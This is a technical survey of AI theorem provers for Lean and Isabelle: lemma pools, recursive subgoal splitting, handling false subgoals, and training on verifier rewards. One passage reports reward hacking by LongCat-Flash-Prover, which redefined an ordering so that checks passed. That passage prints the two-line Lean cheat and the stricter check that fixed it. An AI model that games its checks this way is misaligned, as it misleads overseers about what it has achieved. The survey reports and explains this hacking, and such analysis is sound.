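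One lemma in the library stated that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for every positive x. A miniF2F problem needed almost exactly this result, so ChatGPT copied the lemma and its proof into its answer and cited it. Another lemma gave a formula for the product of 4k for k from 1 to n, with a short proof by induction. The formula didn't help with a problem about the product of (4k + 4)/(4k) for k from 1 to 501, but ChatGPT followed the pattern of its proof to write a new lemma. This lemma showed that the product of the first n such factors is n + 1, which gave the answer 502.

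With human drafts, the system solved 55.3% of the validation set and 50.0% of the test set. Its highest validation score, 57.0%, also includes problems it solved only from model-written drafts. With model-written drafts alone, it solved 45.5% of the test set, the same as the best earlier ChatGPT-based system.

To measure the library's contribution, the team ran the system without the library or the evolver, with 50 attempts per problem on the validation set. The score fell from 50.4% to 47.1%, a difference of eight problems. The gap widened as the library filled up during the run, which is consistent with reuse helping more over time. But among 135 solved problems that were inspected, only 24% of the proofs used a library lemma. About half of those copied the lemma, and the others imitated it. Most miniF2F problems are short, so a lemma library may help less there than on harder problems.

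Prover Agent proves lemmas mainly to find out how a proof might go. It proposes three lemmas, which may be special cases of the theorem, conjectures, or facts that follow from the theorem's hypotheses. A separate model turns them into Lean statements, and the prover gets 20 attempts at each. The prover then makes up to 100 more attempts at the theorem, with the proved lemmas in its prompt.

Prover Agent never writes a sketch whose lemmas must together prove the theorem, so it can drop a lemma that turns out to be false or too hard, losing the 20 attempts it made. In Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a false subgoal makes the whole sketch fail. However, Prover Agent's proved lemmas aren't guaranteed to be useful. Baba and colleagues describe an example in which one lemma was the theorem with n = 3. With that lemma in its prompt, the prover soon settled on induction and completed the proof. In its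 best attempt without lemmas, it also arrived at induction eventually but couldn't work out the details.

The system solved 88.1% of the miniF2F test set with small models and at most 260 attempts per problem. It had already solved 86.9% after revising direct proofs, so the lemma stage added only three problems. On PutnamBench, the lemma stage raised the total from 20 to 25 out of 659. Some of these gains may come from the extra attempts in the lemma stage, although on miniF2F the direct approach had stopped improving by then.

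### Seed-Prover's lemma pool

ByteDance's Seed team went much further with reuse in *Seed-Prover* (2025), published in July of that year. Most provers that write a complete proof at once put the intermediate steps inside the theorem, as `have` lines. Seed-Prover's model writes them as separate lemmas first and then cites them in a short main proof. In this style, the inequality from the beginning of this report looks like this:

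```
lemma square_nonneg (a : ℝ) : 0 ≤ (a - 5/28)^2 := by
  exact sq_nonneg _

lemma expand (a : ℝ) :
    28 * (a - 5/28)^2 = 28 * a^2 - 10 * a + 25/28 := by
  ring

theorem bound (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1 := by
  linarith [square_nonneg a, expand a]
```

Each lemma compiles separately, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. For each hard problem, the system keeps a pool of the lemmas from every attempt, recording each lemma's statement, proof, difficulty and dependencies on other lemmas. A later attempt can therefore succeed by combining lemmas from earlier attempts that failed.

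Seed-Prover has three settings that use different amounts of computation. In the light setting, the model writes a proof and revises it up to 8 or 16 times, using Lean's error messages and a summary of its earlier attempts. It does this for 8 to 16 separate starting points. A run takes one or two hours and produces 64 to 256 proof attempts. The light setting proved the second problem of the 2022 Olympiad, which the same model could otherwise prove only with a budget of 8,192 independent attempts.

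The medium setting runs one such loop inside another. The outer loop revises the main proof. When that proof depends on lemmas the model can't yet prove, an inner loop tries each of them with its own budget of eight starts and eight revisions. Whenever it proves one, the result goes into the prompt for the next revision of the main proof. Some of the finished proofs run to more than 1,000 lines. On PutnamBench, the light setting solved 201 of 657 problems, and running the medium setting on the rest brought the total to 331.

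Both settings work from the model's current idea of how the proof should go, so polishing the details won't help if that idea is wrong. The heavy setting instead begins by collecting facts about the problem without committing to a plan. For a problem about an unknown function, for example, the model might conjecture that the function never takes the same value twice, is periodic, or always increases. It first proposes about 5,000 conjectures.

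The system then tries to prove or disprove each conjecture in the light setting. Even at 64 proofs per conjecture, that could come to 320,000 generated proofs before work on the theorem begins. The system adds the conjectures it proves to the pool, and the model uses them to propose more. After several days, the pool contains thousands of facts, far too many for one prompt. The system ranks them by the model's success rate in proving them, their relevance as judged by another language model, and the length of their proofs. It discards irrelevant lemmas and those with very short proofs, then uses the few hundred best in a medium-setting run on the original problem. The ByteDance team found that the lemmas with the lowest success rates were often the ones the final proof needed.

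### What makes a proved lemma safe to reuse

Software agents often store earlier results in notes or a cache and read them back later. A lemma pool differs because each entry is an exact statement, with all its conditions written out, and a proof that the kernel has accepted. The lemma's truth doesn't depend on which model wrote it, what was in the prompt, or how many attempts failed first. When a later proof cites the lemma, Lean checks that its conditions hold at that point. Nobody has to review its proof again, and repeated citations add no risk. The LEGO-Prover paper says the model can copy a lemma "without fear of causing an error".

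A stored answer from a language model offers none of this. It may be wrong, or right only under conditions that nobody recorded. For example, an answer worked out for positive numbers can end up in an argument about all numbers, with nothing to flag the mismatch.

The heavy setting would be especially vulnerable to an unreliable grader. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, and that the system makes 64 independent attempts to prove a false conjecture. The chance that the grader accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, so almost every false conjecture would get into the pool. The ranking would make this worse, because a false conjecture accepted a few times by mistake would have a low success rate, just like a true one that is very hard to prove. The real figure would probably be lower than 96%, since a grader that rejects a bad argument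 once will often reject it again. With a sound checker, the chance is zero however many attempts the system makes, which is why Seed-Prover can try thousands of conjectures without knowing which are true.

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement of a lemma. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a lemma about subtraction can be true in Lean while its obvious English translation is false. Lean will still apply the lemma correctly, but a model that plans from the English version may make mistakes. A proved lemma can't introduce an error into a Lean proof, but it does take up room in the prompt. Cao and colleagues found that provers do worse when given too many facts, which may be why Seed-Prover passes on only hundreds of lemmas out of thousands.

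Nobody has measured precisely how much the pool itself contributes. The heavy setting solves problems that the medium one doesn't, but it also uses far more computation.

### Results on olympiad problems

In the ByteDance team's tests, Seed-Prover proved 121 of 155 past Olympiad problems (78%). It proved 47 of the 55 easiest, 47 of the 56 in the middle and 27 of the 44 hardest. Combinatorics was its weakest subject, with 7 of 14 problems proved. On the miniF2F test set, it missed one problem. All of these problems were years old, so the model may have seen solutions during training.

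The 2025 Olympiad, held in July, was a better test. The organisers invited ByteDance to take part, and the company's experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for a value instead of a proof, another ByteDance model first suggested candidate answers to use in the formal statement.

| Problem | July 2025 system | Finished before the deadline? | Official points (of 7) | Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 |
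|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy setting | No | 2 | 16.5 hours |
| 2 | Seed-Geometry | Yes | 7 | Under a minute, by Seed-Geometry |
| 3 | Heavy setting | Yes | 7 | 5 hours |
| 4 | Heavy setting | Yes | 7 | 8 hours |
| 5 | Medium setting | Yes | 7 | 1 hour |
| 6 | Not solved | – | 0 | Not solved |

The paper's headline result is five of six problems solved, but Seed-Prover had completed only four by the July 18 deadline. ByteDance Seed (2025) announced an official score of 30 points, equivalent to a silver medal, after three days of work. That score includes two points for a partial proof of Problem 1, which Seed-Prover completed later.

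Problem 2 was a geometry problem, and Lean's library doesn't yet support geometry well enough. A separate program, Seed-Geometry, solved it. That program applies geometric rules until it can deduce nothing more, while a language model suggests points and lines to add to the figure. Seed-Prover itself therefore proved three problems in time and a fourth afterwards.

### Seed-Prover 1.5

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes the successor, which came out in December. The model now sends Lean one lemma at a time. Once a lemma compiles, the program keeps it, and the model can cite it later without repeating its proof. Between lemmas, the model can search Mathlib or run Python experiments. An attempt ends when the theorem is proved, after 28 calls to these tools, or when the text reaches its maximum length.

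The team built a two-part planner around this prover. One model writes a proof in English, and a second turns it into a sketch made of separate lemmas that still contain `sorry`. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. A disproof is a proof of the lemma's negation, so Lean can check it too. If the prover disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch. A timeout doesn't show whether the lemma is true or false, so when the prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the system writes a new English proof for that lemma and splits it again.

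The new version solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems (87.9%) with a compute budget of ten days on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem. The July version's medium setting used 18 days per problem and solved about half. Without the planner, the new prover solved 359 problems, but it had a smaller compute budget in that test, so the 221 extra problems come from both additional computation and better planning.

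The system also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), ByteDance Seed's announcement, reports proofs of the first five Olympiad problems within 16.5 hours, worth 35 of 42 points. The team says neither competition could have leaked into the training data. The Putnam result is more convincing because that exam took place in the same month as the release, whereas Olympiad solutions had been online since July.

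The team was more cautious about research mathematics. The system proved 15 formalized problems from the list of open and solved questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the team described these as relatively simple. The system also proved mistaken formal statements of other problems, which were much easier than the real questions, and the team left those out of the count.

Seed-Prover 1.5 can split a lemma, then split the pieces, up to four levels deep. If that isn't enough, it restarts the search with all the lemmas it has already proved added to the prompt, and can go another four levels. Most of the PutnamBench problems it solved took only a few hours, but some took up to 53.

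## Provers that split subgoals again and again

Recursive splitting is older than Seed-Prover 1.5. A recursive prover runs the same program on the theorem and on every subgoal, so in principle it can build a very long proof from short ones. How well this works depends heavily on the planner.

### POETRY

In 2024, many provers searched for proofs one tactic at a time. A language model generated tactics, the proof assistant applied them, and a search program chose which of the resulting proof states to extend next, often the one whose tactics the model had assigned the highest probability. Such a search can use up its time limit on the details of an intermediate claim that turns out to be useless.

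*Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes POETRY, an Isabelle prover that postpones the proofs of intermediate claims. When its model states such a claim, it writes `sorry` in the same step, and the search continues with the rest of the current level. Once the search finds a complete sketch, POETRY pauses it and starts a new search for each open claim. These searches may leave open claims of their own. If one of them fails, POETRY resumes the paused search and looks for a different sketch.

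The team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to work this way. Isabelle tracks the nesting depth of each line in a structured proof, so a script could split human-written proofs into levels. The script replaced each nested proof with `sorry` and kept the nested proof as a separate training example.

The baseline was the same model, trained on the same proofs without the placeholders and run with an ordinary tactic-by-tactic search. With one attempt per problem, POETRY solved 42.2% of each half of miniF2F. The baseline solved 39.3% of the validation half and 37.3% of the test half, so POETRY's average gain was 3.9 points. POETRY also beat the best earlier search-based system by 5.1 points, but that system used a different model.

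The team also tested both searches on PISA, a set of theorems from Isabelle's standard library and its public archive of proofs. On theorems whose human-written proofs have a single level, the two did about equally well (65.4% for POETRY and 65.5% for the baseline). On theorems whose proofs have several levels, POETRY solved 13.6% and the baseline 11.1%. POETRY proved 99 theorems that the baseline missed, but judging from the totals, the baseline proved roughly 80 that POETRY missed.

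Recursion had a clearer effect on the longest proofs. The longest proof grew from 10 steps to 26 on PISA and from 3 to 18 on miniF2F, although the average PISA proof grew only from 1.62 steps to 2.09. POETRY found an 11-step proof about polynomials in 71 seconds, as three sketches of at most four steps each. The baseline found the same first two steps but reached its 600-second limit before returning to them.

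POETRY has no separate test for false claims. The paper's example is a sketch that proves a + b = b + a by claiming that a = b. Isabelle accepts the sketch, and the mistake shows up only when the search for a proof of a = b fails one level down.

### How Hilbert works

*Hilbert*, from researchers at UC San Diego and Apple, applied recursion to Lean in September 2025 with much stronger models. Its planner is a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best version. Its prover is a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs, and a search engine finds relevant theorems in Mathlib. Given a theorem, Hilbert works as follows:

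1. The prover writes four complete proofs. If Lean accepts one, Hilbert stops.
2. The planner writes up to five search queries, and the search engine returns the five closest Mathlib theorems for each. The planner keeps the ones that look relevant.
3. The planner writes a detailed proof in English, then a Lean sketch with `sorry` in place of each subgoal's proof. It corrects the sketch until Lean accepts it or the allowed corrections run out.
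4. The planner rewrites each subgoal as a separate theorem, with the hypotheses it needs. Hilbert counts the `have` lines to make sure none is missing.
5. The planner replaces each `sorry` in the sketch with a call to the matching theorem. Lean checks the whole file while the separate theorems are still unproved.
6. The prover makes four attempts at each subgoal. If all four fail, the planner judges whether the subgoal is true and provable as stated. If it decides that the subgoal is not, it revises the sketch.
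7. The planner tries to write short proofs of the remaining subgoals. It makes up to six tries at each, with up to six rounds of corrections per try, and abandons any faulty proof longer than 30 lines.
8. Hilbert repeats steps 2 to 7 on each subgoal that is still open, to a maximum depth of five. If that fails too, it writes a new sketch, up to four for each statement.

Lean checks the result of every step except the judgement in step 6. If the planner rejects a true subgoal, Hilbert loses a good sketch, and if it approves a false one, Hilbert wastes computation on it.

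The assembly check in step 5 catches many copying mistakes from step 4, but not all. If the planner changes a subgoal's conclusion, the new theorem usually doesn't fit the gap, and Lean rejects the file. If the planner drops a hypothesis, the theorem still fits, because a theorem with fewer hypotheses is stronger, but it may be false. For example, x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 holds for every positive x but fails for negative x. The Hilbert paper lists missing hypotheses among the common mistakes that the judgement in step 6 detects.

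The same recursive loop has since appeared in work on proving programs correct, including *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

### A competition problem with one level of splitting

Problem 4 of the 2002 AMC 12B, an American school competition, is in miniF2F. The formal version asks for a proof that if n is a positive integer and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number, then n = 42. The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, failed to prove it in more than 8,000 attempts. Hilbert's sketch, slightly simplified, looks like this:

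```
theorem amc_p4 (n : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < n)
    (h₁ : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ).den = 1) : n = 42 := by
  have sum_eq : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ)
      = (41 * n + 42) / (42 * n) := by sorry
  have divides : 42 * n ∣ 41 * n + 42 := by sorry
  have only_one : ∀ k : ℕ, 41 * n + 42 = k * (42 * n) → k = 1 := by sorry
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := divides
  have hk1 := only_one k (by linarith)
  rw [hk1] at hk
  omega
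```

In Lean, `.den` is the denominator of a fraction in lowest terms, so the hypothesis h₁ means the sum is a whole number. The first subgoal adds up the fractions. The second follows from it, because a fraction is a whole number only if its denominator divides its numerator. The third is that the quotient must be 1. With a quotient of 1, 41n + 42 = 42n, so n = 42.

The third subgoal has a short argument. The quotient k can't be 0, because 41n + 42 is positive. If k were 2 or more, the right-hand side would be at least 84n, which is larger than 41n + 42 for every n ≥ 1. The second subgoal takes one sentence to prove on paper, but its Lean proof is the longest of the set because it has to convert between natural numbers, integers and fractions. Hilbert needed only one level of splitting here.

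### Hilbert's results and their cost

Hilbert solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (99.2%) with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 as prover. It also solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems (70.0%), compared with 331 of 657 for the first Seed-Prover. However, the team made several runs on PutnamBench problems without recording how much computation they used. In a second experiment with one run per problem, Hilbert solved 55.9%.

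On PutnamBench, a solved problem took an average of 5,352 model calls, 3,019 Lean checks and 24.4 million tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write). The median was 817 calls, so a small number of hard problems used most of the computation. On miniF2F, the average was 231 calls and 0.9 million tokens. The hardest miniF2F problem took 22.8 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once. Splitting the proof makes this possible because each call needs to include only a small part of it.

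Without the Mathlib search, Hilbert solved three fewer miniF2F problems, and the problems that needed splitting took an average of 862 planner calls instead of 548.

Hilbert's PutnamBench proofs average 1,454 lines, and the longest has 15,306. On miniF2F its proofs average 247 lines, compared with 87 for the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model. Aleph solves more PutnamBench problems with shorter proofs on average, so greater length alone doesn't make a prover better.

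### How much recursion contributed

The Hilbert team reports gains of 16 to 37 points on miniF2F, measured against four attempts by the prover alone. Hilbert uses far more than four attempts' worth of computation, so a fairer baseline is the same prover with thousands of attempts:

| Planner | Prover | Hilbert | Prover alone, 4 attempts | Prover alone, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 90.8% | 74.6% | 92.2% |
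| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 94.7% | 74.6% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 99.2% | 74.6% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 96.7% | 61.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 98.4% | 61.3% | 75.0% |

Against this baseline, the best version's gain shrinks from 24.6 points to 7.0, and the version with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, does slightly worse than its prover alone. The comparison still isn't exact, because a call to Gemini costs much more than a call to a small prover. Hilbert used at most about 11,300 calls on a miniF2F problem, and far fewer than 8,192 on most.

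With the weaker prover, the gain is 23 points even against 8,192 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro can't account for this either, because it solved only about half of the set when it wrote complete proofs on its own. So combining the planner, prover and splitting clearly helps.

The team also varied the maximum depth, using the best pair of models. At depth 0, Hilbert is only the prover with four attempts, and it solved about 75% of the miniF2F test set. It solved 98.4% at depth 2 and 98.7% at depth 3. Increasing the depth from 0 adds the planner, the Mathlib search and the planner's short proofs as well as the splitting, so the whole increase can't be attributed to recursion. Going from depth 2 to depth 5 added two solved problems. When the team turned off the planner's short proofs, Hilbert needed more depth to reach similar scores, which suggests that a stronger model at the leaves can replace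 some of the splitting.

Delta Prover, which used the same planner but split each theorem only once, reached 95.9% on the same set. Most of the gain on miniF2F therefore seems to come from using a strong planner and splitting once or twice. Deeper recursion should matter more on PutnamBench, where the problems are harder, but the depth experiment covered only miniF2F.

A different planner made an enormous difference on PutnamBench. With gpt-oss-120b in place of Gemini, Hilbert solved 88 of 660 problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 of 644 alone, using Lean's error messages to revise its proofs. The team recorded the last stage that each failed run reached:

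| Last stage before failure | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a sketch | 497 (87%) | 79 (27%) |
| Fitting the subgoals back into the sketch | 68 (12%) | 81 (28%) |
| Closing the subgoals | 6 (1%) | 130 (45%) |

The weaker planner rarely produced a usable sketch, so most of its failed runs ended before recursion could help. Gemini failed most often at the leaves, though the two planning stages together accounted for more than half of its failures. The last row also combines subgoals that were true but too hard with false ones, which need a different remedy.

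### Cutting a proof where it breaks

Hilbert decides where to split a theorem before trying a detailed proof with that structure. *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, also known as Mechanic, that uses a failed proof to decide where to split. The model first writes a complete Lean proof from an English one and corrects it for up to four rounds. If errors remain, a program called the Sorrifier replaces the broken parts with `sorry` and keeps the rest.

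The Sorrifier handles one error at a time. If the error is inside a `have` block, it replaces only the proof of the innermost block with `sorry`. Otherwise, it cuts the code at the error and inserts `sorry` there. It then recompiles the proof before making other changes, because one mistake in Lean often causes errors in later lines that are correct. Each remaining `sorry` becomes a subgoal, and the system repeats the whole procedure on it. Qiu and colleagues credit the idea of replacing faulty parts with `sorry` to *APOLLO* (Ospanov, Farnia and Mohit, 2025).

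On miniF2F, the Sorrifier kept an average of 74.5% of the lines of a failed proof's outline, with a range of 5% to 98% for individual proofs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, MechMath solved 242 miniF2F problems, as many as Hilbert, using at most 512 model calls per problem. It also solved every problem from the 2025 Putnam competition except A5, 11 of the 12, at an average cost of $18.50 per solved problem. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports solving all twelve with a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.5, and according to Qiu and colleagues, A5 alone cost that system $1,000.

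Qiu and colleagues compared MechMath with simpler strategies on the first four of these Putnam problems, with a limit of 128 model calls per problem. Starting over after each failed proof solved none, and repeatedly repairing the same proof solved three. MechMath solved all four, and the hardest cost $19.90, compared with $55.70 with repeated repair. The experiment is small and doesn't include a system that splits from a planned sketch, such as Hilbert.

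The MechMath team ran Hilbert on the twelve Putnam problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro as planner and the same budget as MechMath, $100 for most problems. Hilbert solved one, a much lower rate than its 55.9% on PutnamBench. A budget limit hurts a system that spends most of its money on a few very hard problems, and some solutions to older Putnam problems may have been in the models' training data, which would have raised the PutnamBench score. The MechMath team was also rerunning a competitor's system and may have missed settings that matter. Still, MechMath solved eleven with the same planner and budget, so the procedure can make a large difference even when the planner stays the same.

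Cutting a proof at the point of failure keeps its strategy along with its correct lines, which is a weakness when the strategy is wrong. In one test problem, MechMath had to show that every number leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. Its first proof used induction, but the induction hypothesis didn't have the form that the later steps needed, and local repairs couldn't fix that. MechMath wrote a new proof with a stronger hypothesis covering all numbers up to n. The Sorrifier then left only one small gap, the claim that the quotient of two positive numbers is positive.

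### Who copies out the subgoals

A prover can make mistakes when it turns a line of a sketch into a separate theorem. Hilbert has its planner do this step, which the team found more reliable than parsing the code. The planner can also leave out hypotheses that the subgoal doesn't need. In MechMath, a model also chooses the hypotheses, and a second check found extraction mistakes in 3.1% of subgoals on the 2025 Putnam problems and 4.9% on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

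In *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025), a program copies the subgoals out of the proof sketch. Lean converts the sketch into a syntax tree, a record of how its parts fit together, and the program collects from the tree every `have` whose proof is `sorry`. A model doesn't have to reproduce the statements correctly, but the program can't choose which hypotheses are useful. The system allows up to 20 levels of splitting. If a branch goes deeper, the system returns to a statement at least two levels up and splits it another way.

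Gödel's Poetry doesn't yet provide evidence about recursion. It scores 90.4% on miniF2F without splitting, no higher than its prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, scores alone. Davis says splitting improves the score significantly but has not yet fully benchmarked the splitting.

One of Davis's examples shows how little Lean requires of a sketch. The sketch splits the theorem that there are infinitely many primes into five subgoals. The first four build up Euclid's argument that every prime factor of one plus the product of the primes up to n is larger than n. The fifth is the theorem itself, and the last line of the sketch cites it. Lean accepts this because the theorem follows from itself. The fifth subgoal is easier than the original theorem if the prover receives the first four facts as hypotheses, but otherwise the split achieves nothing. To avoid such circularity, MechMath checks whether a subgoal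 has produced an identical subgoal below it, and if so returns to a direct proof attempt.

### False subgoals

Splitting a subgoal again can help if it is true but too hard, but not if it is false. Any sketch that compiles for a false statement must contain at least one false subgoal, so each split leaves another false subgoal to prove. With Hilbert's limits, a false subgoal from the first split could lead to 4 sketches at the next level, then 16, 64 and 256, for a total of 340 useless sketches if the planner misses the error every time.

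In MechMath's runs, a model flagged a logical error in 1.2% of subgoals on the 2025 Putnam problems, 1.5% on the Olympiad problems, 1.2% on miniF2F and 7.1% on a set of number theory problems from ProverBench. These are lower bounds if the model missed any. At a rate of 1.2%, if errors are independent, a proof with 14 subgoals, the average for MechMath's Putnam proofs, has about a 16% chance of at least one false subgoal, and a proof with 45 has about a 42% chance. The ProverBench figure is probably higher partly because four of the 40 theorems in that set were faulty to begin with. One claims that if p is a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, then the product of k² + 1 for k from 0 to p − 2 leaves remainder 4 when divided by p. This is false for p = 3, where the product is 2.

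The defence against false subgoals that takes the least compute is to have a model judge each one, as Hilbert and MechMath do. In a proof for Putnam 2025 Problem A2, MechMath needed to show that y(π − y)/π ≤ sin y for y between 0 and π/2. It tried to derive this from the known bound 2y/π ≤ sin y by claiming that y(π − y)/π ≤ 2y/π. This claim fails at y = 0.5, where the left side is about 0.42 and the right side about 0.32. The checking model found this counterexample, and the system went back to revise the whole proof.

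The claim could not be proved, because for positive y it simplifies to π − y ≤ 2, which is false when y is less than about 1.14. The bound 2y/π is too weak for small y, so the proof needed a different idea there. Local repair would have led to more attempts to prove the same false claim.

Other systems ask a model for such judgements at different times. The planning prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) has a model review the English plan before the sketch is written. The model checks each step for mathematical errors and estimates how awkward it will be in Lean, since an easy step on paper may need a long formal proof. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a check during replanning. While working on a theorem of Burnside about groups, the system had already split one lemma when its mathematics check showed that a helper lemma was false because it lacked a hypothesis.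 The planner corrected the statement before splitting that part further.

These judgements are only as good as the model that makes them. A more reliable option is to prove the subgoal's negation in Lean, as Seed-Prover 1.5 does. The false subgoal from the first section, 28a² − 10a ≥ 0 for every real a, has a short disproof:

```
theorem h.disproof : ¬ (∀ a : ℝ, 0 ≤ 28 * a^2 - 10 * a) := by
  intro h
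  have h2 := h (1/10)
  norm_num at h2
```

The proof assumes the claim and applies it to a = 1/10. The tactic `norm_num` then simplifies the result to 0 ≤ −0.72, a contradiction that completes the proof. Negating only the inequality would give the statement that 28a² − 10a is negative for every a, which is also false (at a = 1 it is 18). For this reason, the prompt in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tells the model to put the entire original statement inside the negation, including its variables and hypotheses.

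The same prompt allows the model to attempt a disproof only if it already has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous argument, not merely because the proof seems hard or the problem is famously open. This rule saves computation on true subgoals, but a false subgoal with no easy counterexample can end up neither proved nor disproved.

Searching for counterexamples before attempting any proofs helps a prover decide which subgoals to try to disprove. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* (2026) describes a system that competed in a contest on theorems from theoretical computer science at the ICML machine learning conference. It splits a theorem into lemmas, looks for counterexamples, proves each lemma separately, builds any missing background theory, and has Lean's kernel check the assembled proof. An ordinary program, not a language model, decides which of the six specialised agents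 runs next and passes Lean's error messages between them unchanged. The system solved 30 of the 34 problems but earned only 600 of the 1,000 points, because the four it missed were worth far more on average than the rest.

The score is for the whole system, so it's unclear how much the counterexample search contributed. Such a search also helps little when the smallest counterexample is enormous. *Goedel-Architect* avoids some of the work lost to nested failures by planning all its lemmas in one graph and revising that graph as a whole, but its planner can still include a false lemma.

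## Training a prover on its own subgoals

Hilbert, DSP+ and Delta Prover use existing models without training them further. But every subgoal a prover closes comes with a kernel-accepted proof, which developers can use to train the next version. Splitting a hard theorem therefore also produces easier theorems on the same subject to train on.

Developers mostly train provers in two ways. In expert iteration, the current model attempts a large set of problems, and developers fine-tune it on the proofs that Lean accepts, then repeat the process. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely.

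### Why a pass or fail is a usable reward

The usual reward is 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. This reward needs no answer key or human judge, and a sound checker never accepts a wrong proof. Suppose a model proves a theorem in one of 1,024 attempts. If a grader that accepts 5% of wrong proofs replaces the checker, about 98% of the rewarded attempts are wrong, and training makes the model better at whatever misled the grader.

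A pass/fail reward gives a prover little to learn from when success is rare. If each attempt at a theorem has a one-in-1,024 chance of success, there is a 97% chance that 32 attempts all fail. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from 32 failures. If the theorem splits into five independent subgoals, each with a one-in-four chance of success per attempt, the chance of proving all five at once is still one in 1,024, but 32 attempts at each subgoal would yield about eight proofs of it on average.

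Lean can also check parts of a failed proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes a method that splits each attempt into tactics and uses Lean to mark the sound steps and the earliest one that fails. The model then gets feedback on individual steps as well as the whole proof.

The reward is only as reliable as the program that runs the checker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe training a 560-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company Meituan. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the pass rate suddenly shot up. The team's program checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. For the inequality from the first section, a cheat of this kind needs only two lines:

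```
instance : LE ℝ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
theorem bound (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1 := trivial
```

The first line redefines "less than or equal to" on the real numbers so that it always holds. The theorem looks the same but is now meaningless. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because it follows from the definitions in the file.

The team wrote a stricter check that inspects the rest of the file, then resumed training from step 80. They compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

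| Requirement | Trained with the loophole | Trained after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The rest of the file also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The cheating model looked nearly perfect, but 71% of its proofs that met the first two requirements failed the stricter check. It also produced far fewer valid proofs than the repaired model.

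### ProD-RL

Human-written proof libraries usually place helper lemmas just before the theorem that needs them. A prover tested with those lemmas in its prompt can cite them instead of inventing its own. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, removed these lemmas from the test prompts and trained a model to propose its own. Their system, ProD-RL, uses Isabelle and starts from Llemma, an open 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics.

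The model writes a proof that may state new lemmas. It then proves each lemma separately, and those proofs may state further lemmas. For example, one theorem gives the size of a set after adding an element x. The model proposed one lemma for the case where x is already in the set and another for the case where it isn't, then used them to prove the theorem.

Isabelle checks each proof with `sorry` in place of the proofs of its lemmas. A proof that passes is "locally correct", and it is "globally correct" if the lemmas have complete proofs too. Training can therefore reward a proved lemma even when the theorem remains unproved. If a theorem needs lemmas A and B and the model proves only B, the proof of B still counts as a success.

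A locally correct proof of the theorem also receives some credit, based on how likely its lemmas are to be provable. A second model estimates this probability for each lemma, and the training program multiplies the estimates. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.5, the proof gets a weight of 0.4, which a penalty for length then reduces. A false lemma should pull the weight towards zero if the second model gives it a low estimate. If the estimate is too high, training favours a bad plan, but Isabelle still won't accept the theorem.

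A model could exploit this scheme by proposing the theorem itself as a lemma. The program therefore discards any proof with a lemma that directly implies the theorem, and removes lemmas the proof doesn't need.

Dong and colleagues compared four models, with 16 attempts per theorem. The held-out theorems come from Isabelle's public archive, and none of the training proofs cite them. The newer theorems were added to the archive after Llemma's training data cutoff.

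| Model | Held-out theorems (4,300) | Newer theorems (2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no lemma proposals | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| The same with reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned to propose lemmas | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| The same with reinforcement learning (ProD-RL) | 45.5% | 39.5% |

Teaching the model to propose lemmas lowered its score on the held-out theorems by 2.6 points. Reinforcement learning then raised the score by 4.7 points, for a net gain of 2.1 points over the best model without lemmas. On the newer theorems, the net gain was 0.1 points, or about two theorems.

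Reinforcement learning helped only the model that proposed lemmas. One likely reason is that 37.7% of the lemmas it proved during training weren't in the original dataset, which gave it more to learn from. Some were rephrased versions of known lemmas, which can still be useful as extra practice. Most of the improvement came on theorems whose human proofs have at most two levels of lemmas, so the experiment gives little evidence about planning deep proofs.

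### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from sketches

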